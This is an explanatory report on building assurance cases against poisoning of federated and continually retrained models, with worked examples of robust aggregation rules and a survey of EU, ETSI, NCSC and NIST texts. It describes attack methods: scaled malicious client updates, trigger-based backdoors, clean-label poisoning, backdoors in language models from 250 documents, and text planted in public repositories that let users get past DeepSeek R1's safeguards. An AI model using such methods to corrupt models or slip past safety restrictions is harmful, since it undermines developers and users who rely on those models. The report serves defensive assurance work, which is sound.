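# Assuring federated and continually retrained models against poisoning

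## How models that keep learning can be poisoned

For most machine-learning models, a developer gathers data, trains the model, tests it and releases it. The model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, then stay fixed. Some models keep learning after release. A phone keyboard learns new words from what millions of people type, and a spam filter learns from the messages its users report. Because this new training data comes from outside the developer's organisation, an attacker can corrupt the model as an ordinary user, without breaking into the developer's systems. Researchers call the deliberate corruption of a model through its training *poisoning*.

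Outside material reaches a model mainly through federated learning, in which users' devices do part of the training, or through a retraining loop, in which the developer trains on data collected from the released model's use. A regulator or customer who wants to know whether such a model is adequately protected may ask for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting.

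### One round of federated learning

Federated learning began at Google as a way to train on what people type and photograph without copying it to a data centre. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure that runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks a random set of clients (the participating phones or organisations) and sends them the current model. Each client trains its copy on its own data, which never leave the client, and sends back an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the original (or, equivalently, the trained model itself). The server combines the updates using a formula called the aggregation rule, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

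In McMahan's version, federated averaging, the rule is a weighted mean. If client *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* training examples in the round, and its update is *u*ₖ, then

combined update = (*n*₁/*n*)·*u*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)·*u*₂ + … + (*n*ₘ/*n*)·*u*ₘ

for a round of *m* clients. A client with twice as many examples counts twice as much. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, still place federated averaging and its variants among the most popular algorithms in real systems.

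Averaging has the well-known weakness that one extreme value can shift the result a long way. Suppose four phones, each with the same number of examples, are training a shared model to flag scam messages. In one round, three honest phones send updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a single parameter. If the fourth phone is also honest and sends 1.0, the average is 1.0. If an attacker controls the fourth phone and sends −11, the four updates add up to −8 and the average is −2, so the parameter moves twice as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

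The attacker could have forced any other average just as easily. To make a plain average of *m* updates equal *U*, the attacker sends *m* times *U* minus the sum of everybody else's updates, which here is 4 × (−2) − 3 = −11. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that this works for any weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight, and for models with any number of parameters. The paper uses *Byzantine* for a client that may send anything, through fault or malice. Adding honest clients doesn't help much. If 999 honest phones each send 1.0, the attacker can still force an average of −2 by sending −2,999. In the four-phone round, a median would have stayed at 0.95. Some designers replace the mean with robust aggregation rules built on this basic idea.

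A server that could see each client's update should easily spot −2,999 among values near 1. But because a single update can leak what its owner typed, federated systems often use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out that this protocol also stops the server from noticing a strange update or tracing it to a client. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows the other clients' updates exactly, but an attacker doesn't need that knowledge. In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker trained a model that did its ordinary job well but misbehaved on chosen inputs, then scaled up the update so it would survive the averaging. One malicious client, selected in one round, was enough to make the shared model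 misbehave on all the chosen inputs.

### Phones, hospitals and banks

How much one client matters depends on what kind of clients they are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual division between *cross-device* and *cross-silo* training. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices, potentially billions of them. A typical round uses 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. Each device will probably take part only once, the server does not address devices by name, and 5% or more of the devices in a round can be expected to drop out. In cross-silo training, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, each with a known identity and nearly always available.

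In cross-device training, the server averages updates from many unknown devices, so each has little influence as long as its update stays within a normal size. In a consortium of ten hospitals with equal amounts of data, one compromised hospital supplies a tenth of the average in every round, even though the consortium knows exactly who its members are.

Cross-device systems have been in commercial use for years. Google has used them to train word prediction and emoji suggestions for its Gboard keyboard, Apple has used them for speech recognition in Siri, and Meta has built its own. Cross-silo projects, which include models that hospitals train on medical records and fraud detectors that banks train on payments, remain less common. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on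 such projects and found that adoption was still limited. The obstacles included privacy law and a lack of trust between the parties.

Google has since changed Gboard's training so that phones send encrypted training examples instead of model updates. The server computes the updates inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the machine that runs only approved code and keeps its contents from the operator. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two arrangements. Under the old one, a Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round and 8.5 million different phones in total. Under the new one, a comparable model took 17.8 million uploads over about six days. Google still calls this federated learning. The change was made for privacy, but it also affects poisoning, because a phone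 can no longer send an extreme update, though it can still send bad examples.

Researchers disagree about how serious a threat poisoning is to cross-device operators. In a word-prediction task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed to compromise only 8 of 80,000 clients to make the model produce the attacker's word half the time. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that much of the literature exaggerates the threat. Some published attacks assume that the attacker controls 25% of clients, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. The team tested attacks on general accuracy using far smaller shares of clients. The target system combined client updates by plain averaging, then the only rule used in deployed applications. On FEMNIST, a handwriting benchmark, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients trained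 on bad data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% sent crafted updates.

They take these results to show that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, which seems too generous. The results are evidence against the idea that a single bad client always stops training from converging. The reason is that the proof by Blanchard and colleagues assumes a Byzantine client in every round, whereas when 0.01% of clients are compromised, a random round of 1,000 includes one only about one time in ten. But losing ten percentage points to one client in ten thousand is a lot, and the experiments don't cover attacks on chosen inputs, such as the one that succeeded with 8 clients in the word-prediction task.

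### The retraining loop

A model can also keep learning without training on users' devices. The developer releases it and gathers field data (records of what the model encountered in use) or feedback (what users did in response). The developer then retrains the model on this material and tests the result. If the tests go well, the developer replaces the current model with the retrained one, a decision called *promotion*. The new model produces new field data, and the process repeats.

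Cursor, which makes a programming tool, runs a fast version of this loop for its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the steps. Software in the product records how programmers respond to the model's work. Cursor turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions into reward signals, numbers that mark a response as good or bad, and uses them to adjust all the model's parameters. It then runs automatic tests to check for significant regressions and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

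Other developers release new models more slowly. The launch process that Avent and colleagues describe for federated models includes manual quality checks, a live comparison in which some devices run the new model and others the old, and a staged rollout, so that the developer can withdraw a bad version before it reaches many people. As this example suggests, federated training can serve as the retraining step in the loop.

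Attackers can poison a model after its release if it keeps learning from new data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists three incidents in which attackers tried this in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. In 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from conversations. Users poisoned it, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift its spam filter so that later malicious mail would pass. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify that family.

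### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker sends

The incidents differ in aim. *Untargeted poisoning* lowers a model's overall accuracy. An untargeted attack on the scam filter would make it miss all kinds of scams and block genuine messages, until people turned it off. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it, because the damage is large and widespread.

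*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker chooses. Suppose the attacker wants the filter to pass scams that imitate one bank, and the developer's test set of 10,000 messages contains five such scams. If the filter used to catch all five and now misses them, measured accuracy drops by 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to hold up a release. Overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has not been poisoned in this way. The VirusTotal case was a targeted attack.

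A *backdoor* is a form of targeted poisoning in which a feature of the input, called the trigger, makes the model behave as the attacker chose. The filter might work normally except that it passes any message containing a certain odd phrase, which the attacker then puts in every scam. A trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels any car with a racing stripe as a bird, so nobody has to alter the photograph.

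Attacks differ in method as well as purpose. In *data poisoning*, the attacker supplies bad examples, and uncompromised training software learns from them. In *model poisoning*, the attacker interferes with the model directly, which in federated learning means sending a crafted update such as the −11 above. In the word-prediction experiment, data poisoning needed 400 clients to achieve what crafted updates did with 8. In an ordinary retraining loop, the developer computes every update, so an outsider can use only data poisoning unless he gains access to the code or the model file.

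Weaker attacks can still do harm, though. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites work by Anthropic researchers who planted backdoors in language models with just 250 malicious documents, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. If that pattern holds for other models, an upper limit on the attacker's *fraction* of the training data may be less reassuring than it seems, because the same 250 documents would work just as well in a larger dataset, where they make up a smaller fraction. The finding concerns large language models, and a small message filter may behave differently.

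Continued training can also work against the attacker. According to NIST, models forget most backdoors inserted through client updates once the compromised clients stop participating regularly. But an attacker who keeps participating can keep refreshing the backdoor. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, fewer than 1% of clients were enough to keep the model from unlearning it.

### Why a case for a fixed model runs out

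Assurance cases come from fields such as aviation, where regulators often require them before a system may operate. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) uses a small drone as its running example, and the drone's battery can illustrate each part of a case. The *claim* is the statement that the case has to establish: "The battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight." The *evidence* supports the claim. Suppose the battery monitor reads 80%, and earlier flights on the same route never used more than 50%. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, here that the charge exceeds the most that any such flight has needed. An *assumption* is something the argument relies on without proving it, such as that today's wind is no stronger than on those earlier days. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt any of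 this, and the paper words one as an exception: "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." The team can answer it with a recent calibration record. If they have none, the doubt remains and the claim is weaker.

Now suppose the developer of the scam filter tests version 1 thoroughly, finds no backdoor and writes a sound case based on that result. A week later, people's phones are running version 2. The test report is still accurate, but it describes parameters that are no longer in use. Gohar and colleagues list data drift, an unnoticed change in conditions after the evidence was gathered, among the defeaters that undermine evidence. A model that keeps learning is meant to change in this way, and an attacker can influence how it changes.

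A fixed model can be poisoned only until training ends, and an auditor can in principle examine everything that went into it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that in federated learning, attackers can poison the model throughout its deployment because clients keep updating it. An attacker can therefore wait until an audit is over before sending poisoned updates.

The developer also cannot write a new case for every version. At Composer's fastest pace, one new version every five hours, a case that its owners review once a year would have to cover about 1,750 versions. The main claim therefore has to be about the process that produces the versions: who may contribute to training, how much any contributor can change the model, and which checks a retrained model must pass before release. Some evidence, such as the tests on the version about to be released, still has to be new each time.

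## Writing the claim and listing every route into training

A claim that a model is safe from poisoning is testable only if it specifies the attacker, how much of the training they control and for how long, and the most harm they can cause. "Our scam filter is safe from poisoning" specifies none of these. Any model fails against an attacker who controls every client or can edit the finished file, so the claim has to limit the attacker's control. It also has to define how much harm is acceptable, since one extra scam in a million getting through hardly matters.

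### The example system

From here on, the worked examples all use the same invented scam-message filter for phones. Its figures are also invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

Two parts of the filter keep learning. The first is a shared model, which phones train by federated learning. Users have enrolled 2,000,000 phones. The server picks 50 at random for each round and runs 10,000 rounds a year. The developer set the aggregation rule to tolerate up to 5 bad clients among the 50. The second part is a classifier that the developer retrains every week on its own servers, using 100,000 new reports in which users mark messages as scams or genuine.

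Federated training runs 10,000 rounds a year with 50 phones in each, which makes 500,000 places, so each of the 2 million phones takes part once every four years on average. An attacker with 2,000 phones, or 0.1% of the total, would get about 500 places a year, or one every 20 rounds.

### A weak and a strong wording

A developer in a hurry might write, "Malicious users cannot significantly affect the scam filter." The table compares each part of that claim with a stronger version.

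| Part of the claim | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "the scam filter" | Every released version of the shared model and of the weekly classifier |
| Which attacker | "malicious users" | Outsiders who know how the training and its defences work, but have no access to the developer's staff or systems |
| Controlling how much | Not stated | At most 2,000 of the 2,000,000 phones and 500 of the 100,000 weekly reports |
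| For how long | Not stated | Any period of 12 months |
| At most what harm | "cannot significantly affect" | On the same test messages, the filter misses at most 2 percentage points more of all scams than the last fully audited version did, and at most 5 points more of the scams that imitate any one of 40 listed banks |

The first row sets the boundary of the assessment. Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025), in *AI Security Assurance*, call what falls inside it the target of evaluation, which includes data pipelines and interfaces as well as models. They separate it from the assurance target, the measurable security goals that the system has to meet. Their framework is conceptual and they have not yet tried it on a real system, but the distinction is useful because a developer can meet a demanding goal by quietly leaving the weekly classifier outside the boundary.

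In the strong wording, the attacker knows the defences. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the system *white-box*, and one with little or no knowledge *black-box*. It is risky for a developer to assume only black-box attacks, even though they are more practical. Every phone selected for a round receives the current model, and a former employee or a published paper can reveal the rest. A claim that depends on secrecy becomes false once the secret gets out, and the developer may not notice.

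The limit of 500 reports, 0.5% of the weekly total, may be too loose to protect small banks. If a small bank's customers file only 200 honest reports a week and the attacker aims all 500 false ones at scams imitating that bank, the attacker supplies 71% of that week's training reports about the bank. NIST describes such attacks on a subgroup of inputs and says the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the subgroup's size. It also cites a proof that no defence can stop all such attacks. The developer of the example system would therefore need a separate limit on reports about each bank, or would have to accept a weaker promise for small banks.

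The period matters because each round's random selection gives the attacker another chance. Suppose a stronger attacker controls 1% of the phones and so gets, on average, half a place per round. The aggregation rule fails to tolerate this attacker if 6 or more of the 50 selected phones are the attacker's. The chance of that is about 1 in 92,000 in any single round, but about 1 in 10 over a year of 10,000 rounds. The developer should also justify the share it assumes, because how large a share real attackers could control is disputed.

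The last row uses a fixed, audited version as the baseline rather than the previous release. If each weekly classifier only had to come within half a point of the one before, the filter could lose 26 points in a year without failing a test.

The harm limit covers only scams that the developer can list and collect, but a backdoor's trigger can be any phrase. NIST reports research showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. No test set can therefore establish a limit on the harm from an unknown trigger. The developer should record this gap as an open defeater, and can add a promise that doesn't depend on knowing the trigger, such as withdrawing a bad version within 24 hours of the first confirmed report.

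### Finding the routes

A precise claim can still leave out an important attacker. The strong wording above excludes anyone with access to the developer's staff or systems, so the case needs a second claim covering those attackers. To find such omissions, the developer can list every route by which someone could influence training.

One way to do this is to work backwards from the released model file:

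1. Write down everything that determined its parameters: the starting model, the data or client updates, the training code and the settings.
2. For each item, write down what produced it, and keep going until every line ends in a person or an organisation.
3. For each of those people or organisations, record what they can write to, how much they can write, and whether they can see the effect.
4. Do the same for the test messages and the pass marks, because an attacker who can change those can get a poisoned version released.

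The last step often shows that the training and test data share a source. If the developer draws its test messages from user reports, people who file false reports are adding to both the training set and the test set.

The list should include routes that engineers would not call training. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) defines continual learning more broadly, as any case in which data collected during operation affect the model's behaviour. By that definition, a list of blocked phrases that the filter updates from user complaints is a route, even though no parameter changes.

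Suppose also that the example system's classifier began as a language model the developer bought, and that the developer adds a public collection of scam messages at each retraining. The list then looks like this.

| Route | Who can write to it | How much | Does the writer see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client updates | Anyone with an enrolled phone | One update each time the server picks the phone | Yes, the phone receives the current model |
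| Field data (message texts) | Anyone who can send a user a message | Unlimited sending, but a text reaches the classifier only if somebody reports it | Yes, by messaging a phone of their own |
| Labels and ratings | Anyone with the app | Unlimited, unless the developer caps reports per account | Yes, at the next weekly release |
| Outside datasets | The maintainers and anyone whose submissions they accept | Up to the dataset's whole share of the training data | Yes, by trying the released filter |
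| Bought base model | The supplier, and anyone who could write to the supplier's data | Every starting parameter | Yes, the supplier has its own copy |
| Pipeline staff and tools | Employees, contractors and authors of software libraries | Anything, unless a second person must approve changes | Staff see even the test results; library authors see only the released filter |

Field data and labels need separate rows because an attacker may control one without the other. A scammer who sends messages chooses the text but not how the recipients label it. NIST calls poisoning without control of the labels *clean-label*, and it can work even when every label is correct. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam full of words that are common in legitimate email. The messages were correctly labeled as spam, but training on them made the filter block legitimate email containing the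 same words. Attackers can also exploit data that no person labels. Systems that detect attacks on industrial plants often retrain on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. According to NIST, an attacker can imitate the readings of corrupted sensors during that retraining, so that the detector accepts them as normal and misses the real attack later.

The factor in the last column affects how well an attacker can learn from mistakes. Someone who files false reports, checks the next release and adjusts gets 52 attempts a year at the weekly classifier. Without feedback, the same person would have to guess what works.

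An attacker can reach a developer through a supplier. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. A company that built a product on R1 could have acquired the weakness with it. Attacks can also come through training tools. NIST cites one that lowers accuracy on chosen categories by tampering only with the random numbers used during training, so inspecting the data would not reveal it.

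Attackers can also combine routes. A backdoor, for example, needs both a route into training and a way to show the finished model the trigger, which a scammer has by sending scams. It therefore helps to go through the list once for each kind of attacker. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a questionnaire that works this way. The system's owner picks one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and scores from 0 to 1 how far the system meets the conditions for an attack and how serious each kind of damage would be. Software then combines the answers with published success rates and ranks the attacks. The team tried the method on six applications, including an email security system, and reported close agreement with experts. A ranking helps a developer decide what to work on first, but it doesn't establish that any route is closed.

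### What official texts require

The EU's AI Act will require protection against poisoning, but only for systems in its high-risk categories. These probably cover a model that helps to diagnose patients but not a scam filter on phones. An amendment in 2026 postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, and the artificialintelligenceact.eu page on *Article 15*, which deals with poisoning, both give these dates.

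*Article 15*, as it stood on the European Commission's page in April 2026, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Anyone preparing a case should check this wording against the amended Act.

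Two details of the article's wording matter for models that keep learning. A user who files false reports may not count as unauthorised, because the developer lets users file reports. The article also describes model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", and data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set. A crafted client update fits neither description exactly. The general duty to resist attacks probably covers it anyway, but a developer who used the article as a list of routes could miss client updates, the main route in federated learning.

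A separate paragraph covers systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. These loops can form without an attacker. If the scam filter wrongly blocks messages from a small charity, users never see them and cannot mark them as genuine, so the next version is trained without the reports that could correct the error. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) therefore places feedback loops under ordinary robustness, separate from deliberate attacks. But an attacker could start such a loop on purpose by submitting a few false reports about the charity, so the two paragraphs should be analysed together.

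Article 15 sets no limit on the attacker's share or on the harm. The developer has to show that the level of protection is appropriate. Harmonised standards should eventually make this easier, because under the Act a system that conforms to them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. By October 2026 only one had appeared for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management. In May, European standards bodies circulated a draft on security, the CEN-CENELEC *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). According to a summary by DIN, the German standards institute, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate.

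ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a finished European standard, covers more of the practical steps. It requires developers to check and clean their data, and to repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. They must also document where public training data came from, and create and test a recovery plan. The standard only recommends that developers cover data poisoning when they analyse threats, and that system operators be able to restore a known good state. It sets no numerical limits, so a developer could follow all of it and still not know how many false reports the classifier can withstand.

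ETSI also recommends new security tests after a "major" update but doesn't define "major". None of the example system's 10,000 yearly rounds would seem major alone, but together they could change the model completely. The developer needs to define how much change from the last tested version triggers a new test. Medical device manufacturers can agree a plan for such changes with the regulator in advance. The NCSC is stricter. It says developers should treat any retrained model as a new one, and may need to test it as rigorously as the original. It lets the developer decide how much to test, and says its principles are not a comprehensive assurance framework or a checklist.

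ISO/IEC (2026) published the newest international text, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026. ISO's abstract, quoted on the page *ISO/IEC 27090*, describes it as guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats to AI systems, including data poisoning. A developer who follows such guidance still has to show that its chosen measures work on its own system.

NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks and defences imposes no requirements either, and as Shapira and colleagues note, it leaves decisions about risk to the system's owner. According to NIST, developers have adopted many defences because they appear to work in practice, without any proof of security. NIST also warns that a motivated attacker can craft updates that get past robust aggregation rules. The developer of the example system therefore cannot just install such a rule, but has to show what it guarantees when 5 of the 50 clients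 are bad.

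## Choosing an aggregation rule and reading its guarantee

Most robust aggregation rules come with a theorem that bounds how far bad updates can move the result. A developer can cite such a theorem as evidence in an assurance case, provided the claim it supports is no stronger than the theorem. For the example system, the developer needs to know what each rule guarantees when 5 of the 50 phones in a round are bad.

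### How the rules work

Suppose five phones are training a single parameter. Four honest phones send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, which have a mean of 1.2. The fifth, controlled by an attacker, sends −11, and the plain average of all five drops to −1.24. The server isn't told which phone is malicious, but the developer has set it to tolerate one malicious phone.

In *norm bounding*, or clipping, the server shrinks any update longer than a set threshold down to that threshold before averaging, without changing the update's direction. An update's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. With a threshold of 2, the attacker's −11 becomes −2 and the average becomes 0.56. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) points out that honest updates pass through unchanged if the threshold is above their usual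 length. If the threshold is far above that length, though, the result is close to a plain average.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter separately, here 1.0. The *trimmed mean* also works parameter by parameter. To tolerate *f* bad clients, the server drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values and averages the rest. Here it drops −11 and 2.0, and the average of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1 is 0.93. Under both rules, the attacker gains nothing by sending −1,000 instead of −11. But sending 0.7, which looks like an honest update, would have had exactly the same effect as −11.

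Rules that treat each parameter separately can also miss an unusual combination of values. Suppose honest phones send the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the attacker sends (3, 1). Both of the attacker's numbers are within the honest range, but no honest phone sends such a pair. Partly for this reason, *RoPoLL* (2026), a method for combining scores from several language models, uses a rule that compares whole sets of scores.

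*Krum* compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* nearest updates, where *n* is the number of clients and the update itself counts as one of the nearest, at distance zero. The server then outputs the update with the lowest total. In the example, *n* − *f* is 4, so each phone's total covers the three nearest other phones. The phone that sent 1.1 scores 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.9² = 0.98. The phones that sent 1.0, 0.7 and 2.0 score 1.10, 1.94 and 3.50, and the attacker scores about 427, so Krum outputs 1.1.

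*MultiKrum* uses the same scores but averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If it averages four here, it leaves out only the attacker's update and returns 1.2, the mean of the honest updates.

In *Bulyan*, the server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the winning update each time, until it has selected *n* − 2*f* updates. For each parameter, it then averages the *n* − 4*f* selected values closest to the median. With 5 bad clients in 50, it selects 40 updates and averages 30 values per parameter. Bulyan needs at least 4*f* + 3 clients, so tolerating one bad phone requires at least seven phones, more than the five in the example.

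The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For a single parameter it equals the ordinary median, so it gives 1.0 here. With more than one parameter, the server has to approximate it in repeated steps. *RoPoLL* uses this rule, which has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of the number of bad clients.

Another family of rules *filters along the direction of greatest variance*. A small group of bad updates can move the average far only if they point the same way, which increases the spread in that direction. The server finds the direction in which the updates spread most, removes or down-weights the updates furthest out along it, and repeats until the spread is small enough. In the example there is only one direction, and removing −11 leaves the honest mean of 1.2. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source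 library of the same name that includes a filter of this kind and most of the other rules above.

### The definition of (*f*, *ν*)-robustness

To compare such different formulas, researchers need one measure. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed the one that later papers have widely adopted. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the clients' updates and *F* the aggregation rule. The rule is (*f*, *ν*)-robust if, for every group *S* of *n* − *f* clients,

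‖*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *x̄*‖² ≤ *ν* × (1/(*n* − *f*)) × Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̄*‖²

where *x̄* is the mean update of the group and the sum runs over its members. The double bars stand for length. In words, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean is at most *ν* times the honest clients' variance. The inequality has to hold for every group of that size because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. A smaller *ν* means a stronger guarantee.

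In the five-phone example, the honest variance is 0.235. The trimmed mean is 0.93, which misses the honest mean by 0.27, a squared error of 0.30 times the variance. With one bad client in five, the theorem allows a squared error of up to 2.67 times the variance, or a miss of 0.79. The guarantee covers the worst updates anyone could construct, so most rounds should turn out better.

If all honest clients send the same update, their variance is zero, and a robust rule has to output exactly that update. Norm bounding followed by a plain average does not always do this. Suppose 45 honest phones send 1, five attackers send −2, and the threshold is 2. The average is 0.7 rather than 1, so no value of *ν* satisfies the inequality. Norm bounding still limits the harm, because the five attackers can contribute at most 0.2 to the average. A developer who relies on it would need to argue from that limit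 rather than from the inequality.

No rule can make *ν* arbitrarily small. Suppose 45 phones send 0 and five send 1. If those five are the attackers, the honest phones agree on 0, so the rule has to output 0. But the server would receive the same 50 numbers if the five were honest and the attackers were among the phones that sent 0, so the rule would output 0 then too. The honest mean would be 5/45, or 0.11, and the squared error would be one eighth of the honest variance. Allouah and colleagues use this argument to prove that *ν* is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for any rule, which is 0.125 for 5 bad clients in 50.

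### Comparing the rules for 5 bad clients in 50

For each rule, the table gives the best *ν* proved in the papers discussed here and a lower bound on the rule's true *ν*. The formulas for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from the proofs by Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | Proven *ν* | For 5 in 50 | Cannot be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping around a running estimate | 2*f*/(*n* − 3*f*) | 0.29 | 0.125 |
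| Trimmed mean | 6*f*/(*n* − 2*f*) × (1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*)) | 0.84 | 0.125 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 45 updates | (√(*n* − 2*f*) + √(2*f*) + *f*/√(*n* − *f*))² / (*n* − 2*f*) | 2.62 | 0.50 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 × (1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*))² | 5.06 | 0.96 |
| Geometric median | 4 × (1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*))² | 5.06 | 0.96 |
| Krum | (√2 + 1)² × (*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*) | 6.56 | 1.14 |

The trimmed mean's 0.84 is lower than the smallest value possible for Krum or either of the medians, so better proofs for those rules could not remove its advantage. The medians do badly when honest clients disagree. Suppose 22 honest phones send −1 and 23 send +1, so that their mean is close to zero. If the five attackers send +1, the median is +1, almost a full unit from the honest mean.

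The figures for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Practitioners had preferred MultiKrum to Krum for years because it worked better in experiments, but nobody had proved that it was robust. The new proof starts from the fact that, with 5 bad clients in 50, any update's 45 nearest neighbours include at least 40 honest ones. A bad update gets a low score only if it is close to those neighbours, so a low-scoring one cannot be very far from the honest mean. The paper also lowered the bound for Krum slightly, from 6.75. MultiKrum's true *ν* could still be anywhere from 0.50 to 2.62, so it is unknown whether it beats the trimmed mean in the worst case.

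A refined form of norm bounding has the lowest figure. The server starts with a guess at the average, clips each update's difference from that guess, uses the clipped differences to adjust the guess, and repeats. Earlier theory set the clipping threshold using the honest clients' variance, which the server cannot know. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) instead reset the threshold at each step to the 2*f*-th largest distance from the current guess, which is the tenth largest for 5 bad clients in 50. They prove that *ν* approaches 0.29 as the steps continue, so a developer has to run enough steps for the bound to apply.

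A small *ν* doesn't ensure that a rule will do well in practice. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, across 17 clients, 4 of them bad, with very different data on each. They ran five attacks against each rule and recorded the highest accuracy the model reached during training. Under the attack that hurt each rule most, the trimmed mean reached 27% and the geometric median 58%, even though the trimmed mean's proven *ν* for 4 bad clients in 17 is less than half the geometric median's. The coordinate-wise median has the same proven *ν* as the geometric median but reached only 19%. Krum reached 10%, no better than guessing.

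The same experiment also tested *nearest neighbour mixing*, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates nearest to it, including itself, before applying any of these rules. This raised the worst results to between 70% and 79% for all four rules. The theory does not predict this improvement. With mixing, the proven coefficient is at most 8*f*/(*n* − *f*) × (*ν* + 1), where *ν* is the rule's coefficient without mixing. For the medians with 5 bad clients in 50, that is 5.39, slightly worse than without mixing. An assurance case can cite the proven coefficient as a limit, but the developer should choose between rules by testing them.

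Comparing coefficients from papers that define robustness differently is also unsafe. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) uses plain distances where Allouah's definition uses squared ones, and its bound for the coordinate-wise median grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters and 5 bad clients in 50, the bound is 2,250, whereas the same rule has a *ν* of 5.06 in the table.

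### What the guarantee covers

For a single round with at most 5 bad phones among the 50, the guarantee puts the trimmed mean's output within 0.92 standard deviations (the square root of 0.84) of the honest mean. The proof works parameter by parameter, so this bound holds for each one. For Krum and the geometric median, the proof limits only the total error, which could be concentrated in a few parameters.

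The developer cares more about the model that comes out of thousands of rounds. Training tries to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model is on the training data. The *gradient* is the slope of the loss as the parameters change, and it is zero where the loss is at a minimum. For a simple version of training in which every client computes a gradient on all its data in every round, Allouah and colleagues prove that

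squared gradient of the honest loss ≤ 4*νG*² + 4*L* × (starting loss − lowest possible loss)/*T*

where the honest loss is the average loss over the honest clients. *G*² is an upper limit on the variance of their gradients, *L* limits how sharply the gradient can change, and *T* is the number of rounds. More rounds shrink the second term towards zero, but they don't affect the first. Training therefore gets close to a point where the honest loss is flat and may never reach it. In the example system, the first term is about 3.4*G*² with the trimmed mean and 26*G*² with Krum.

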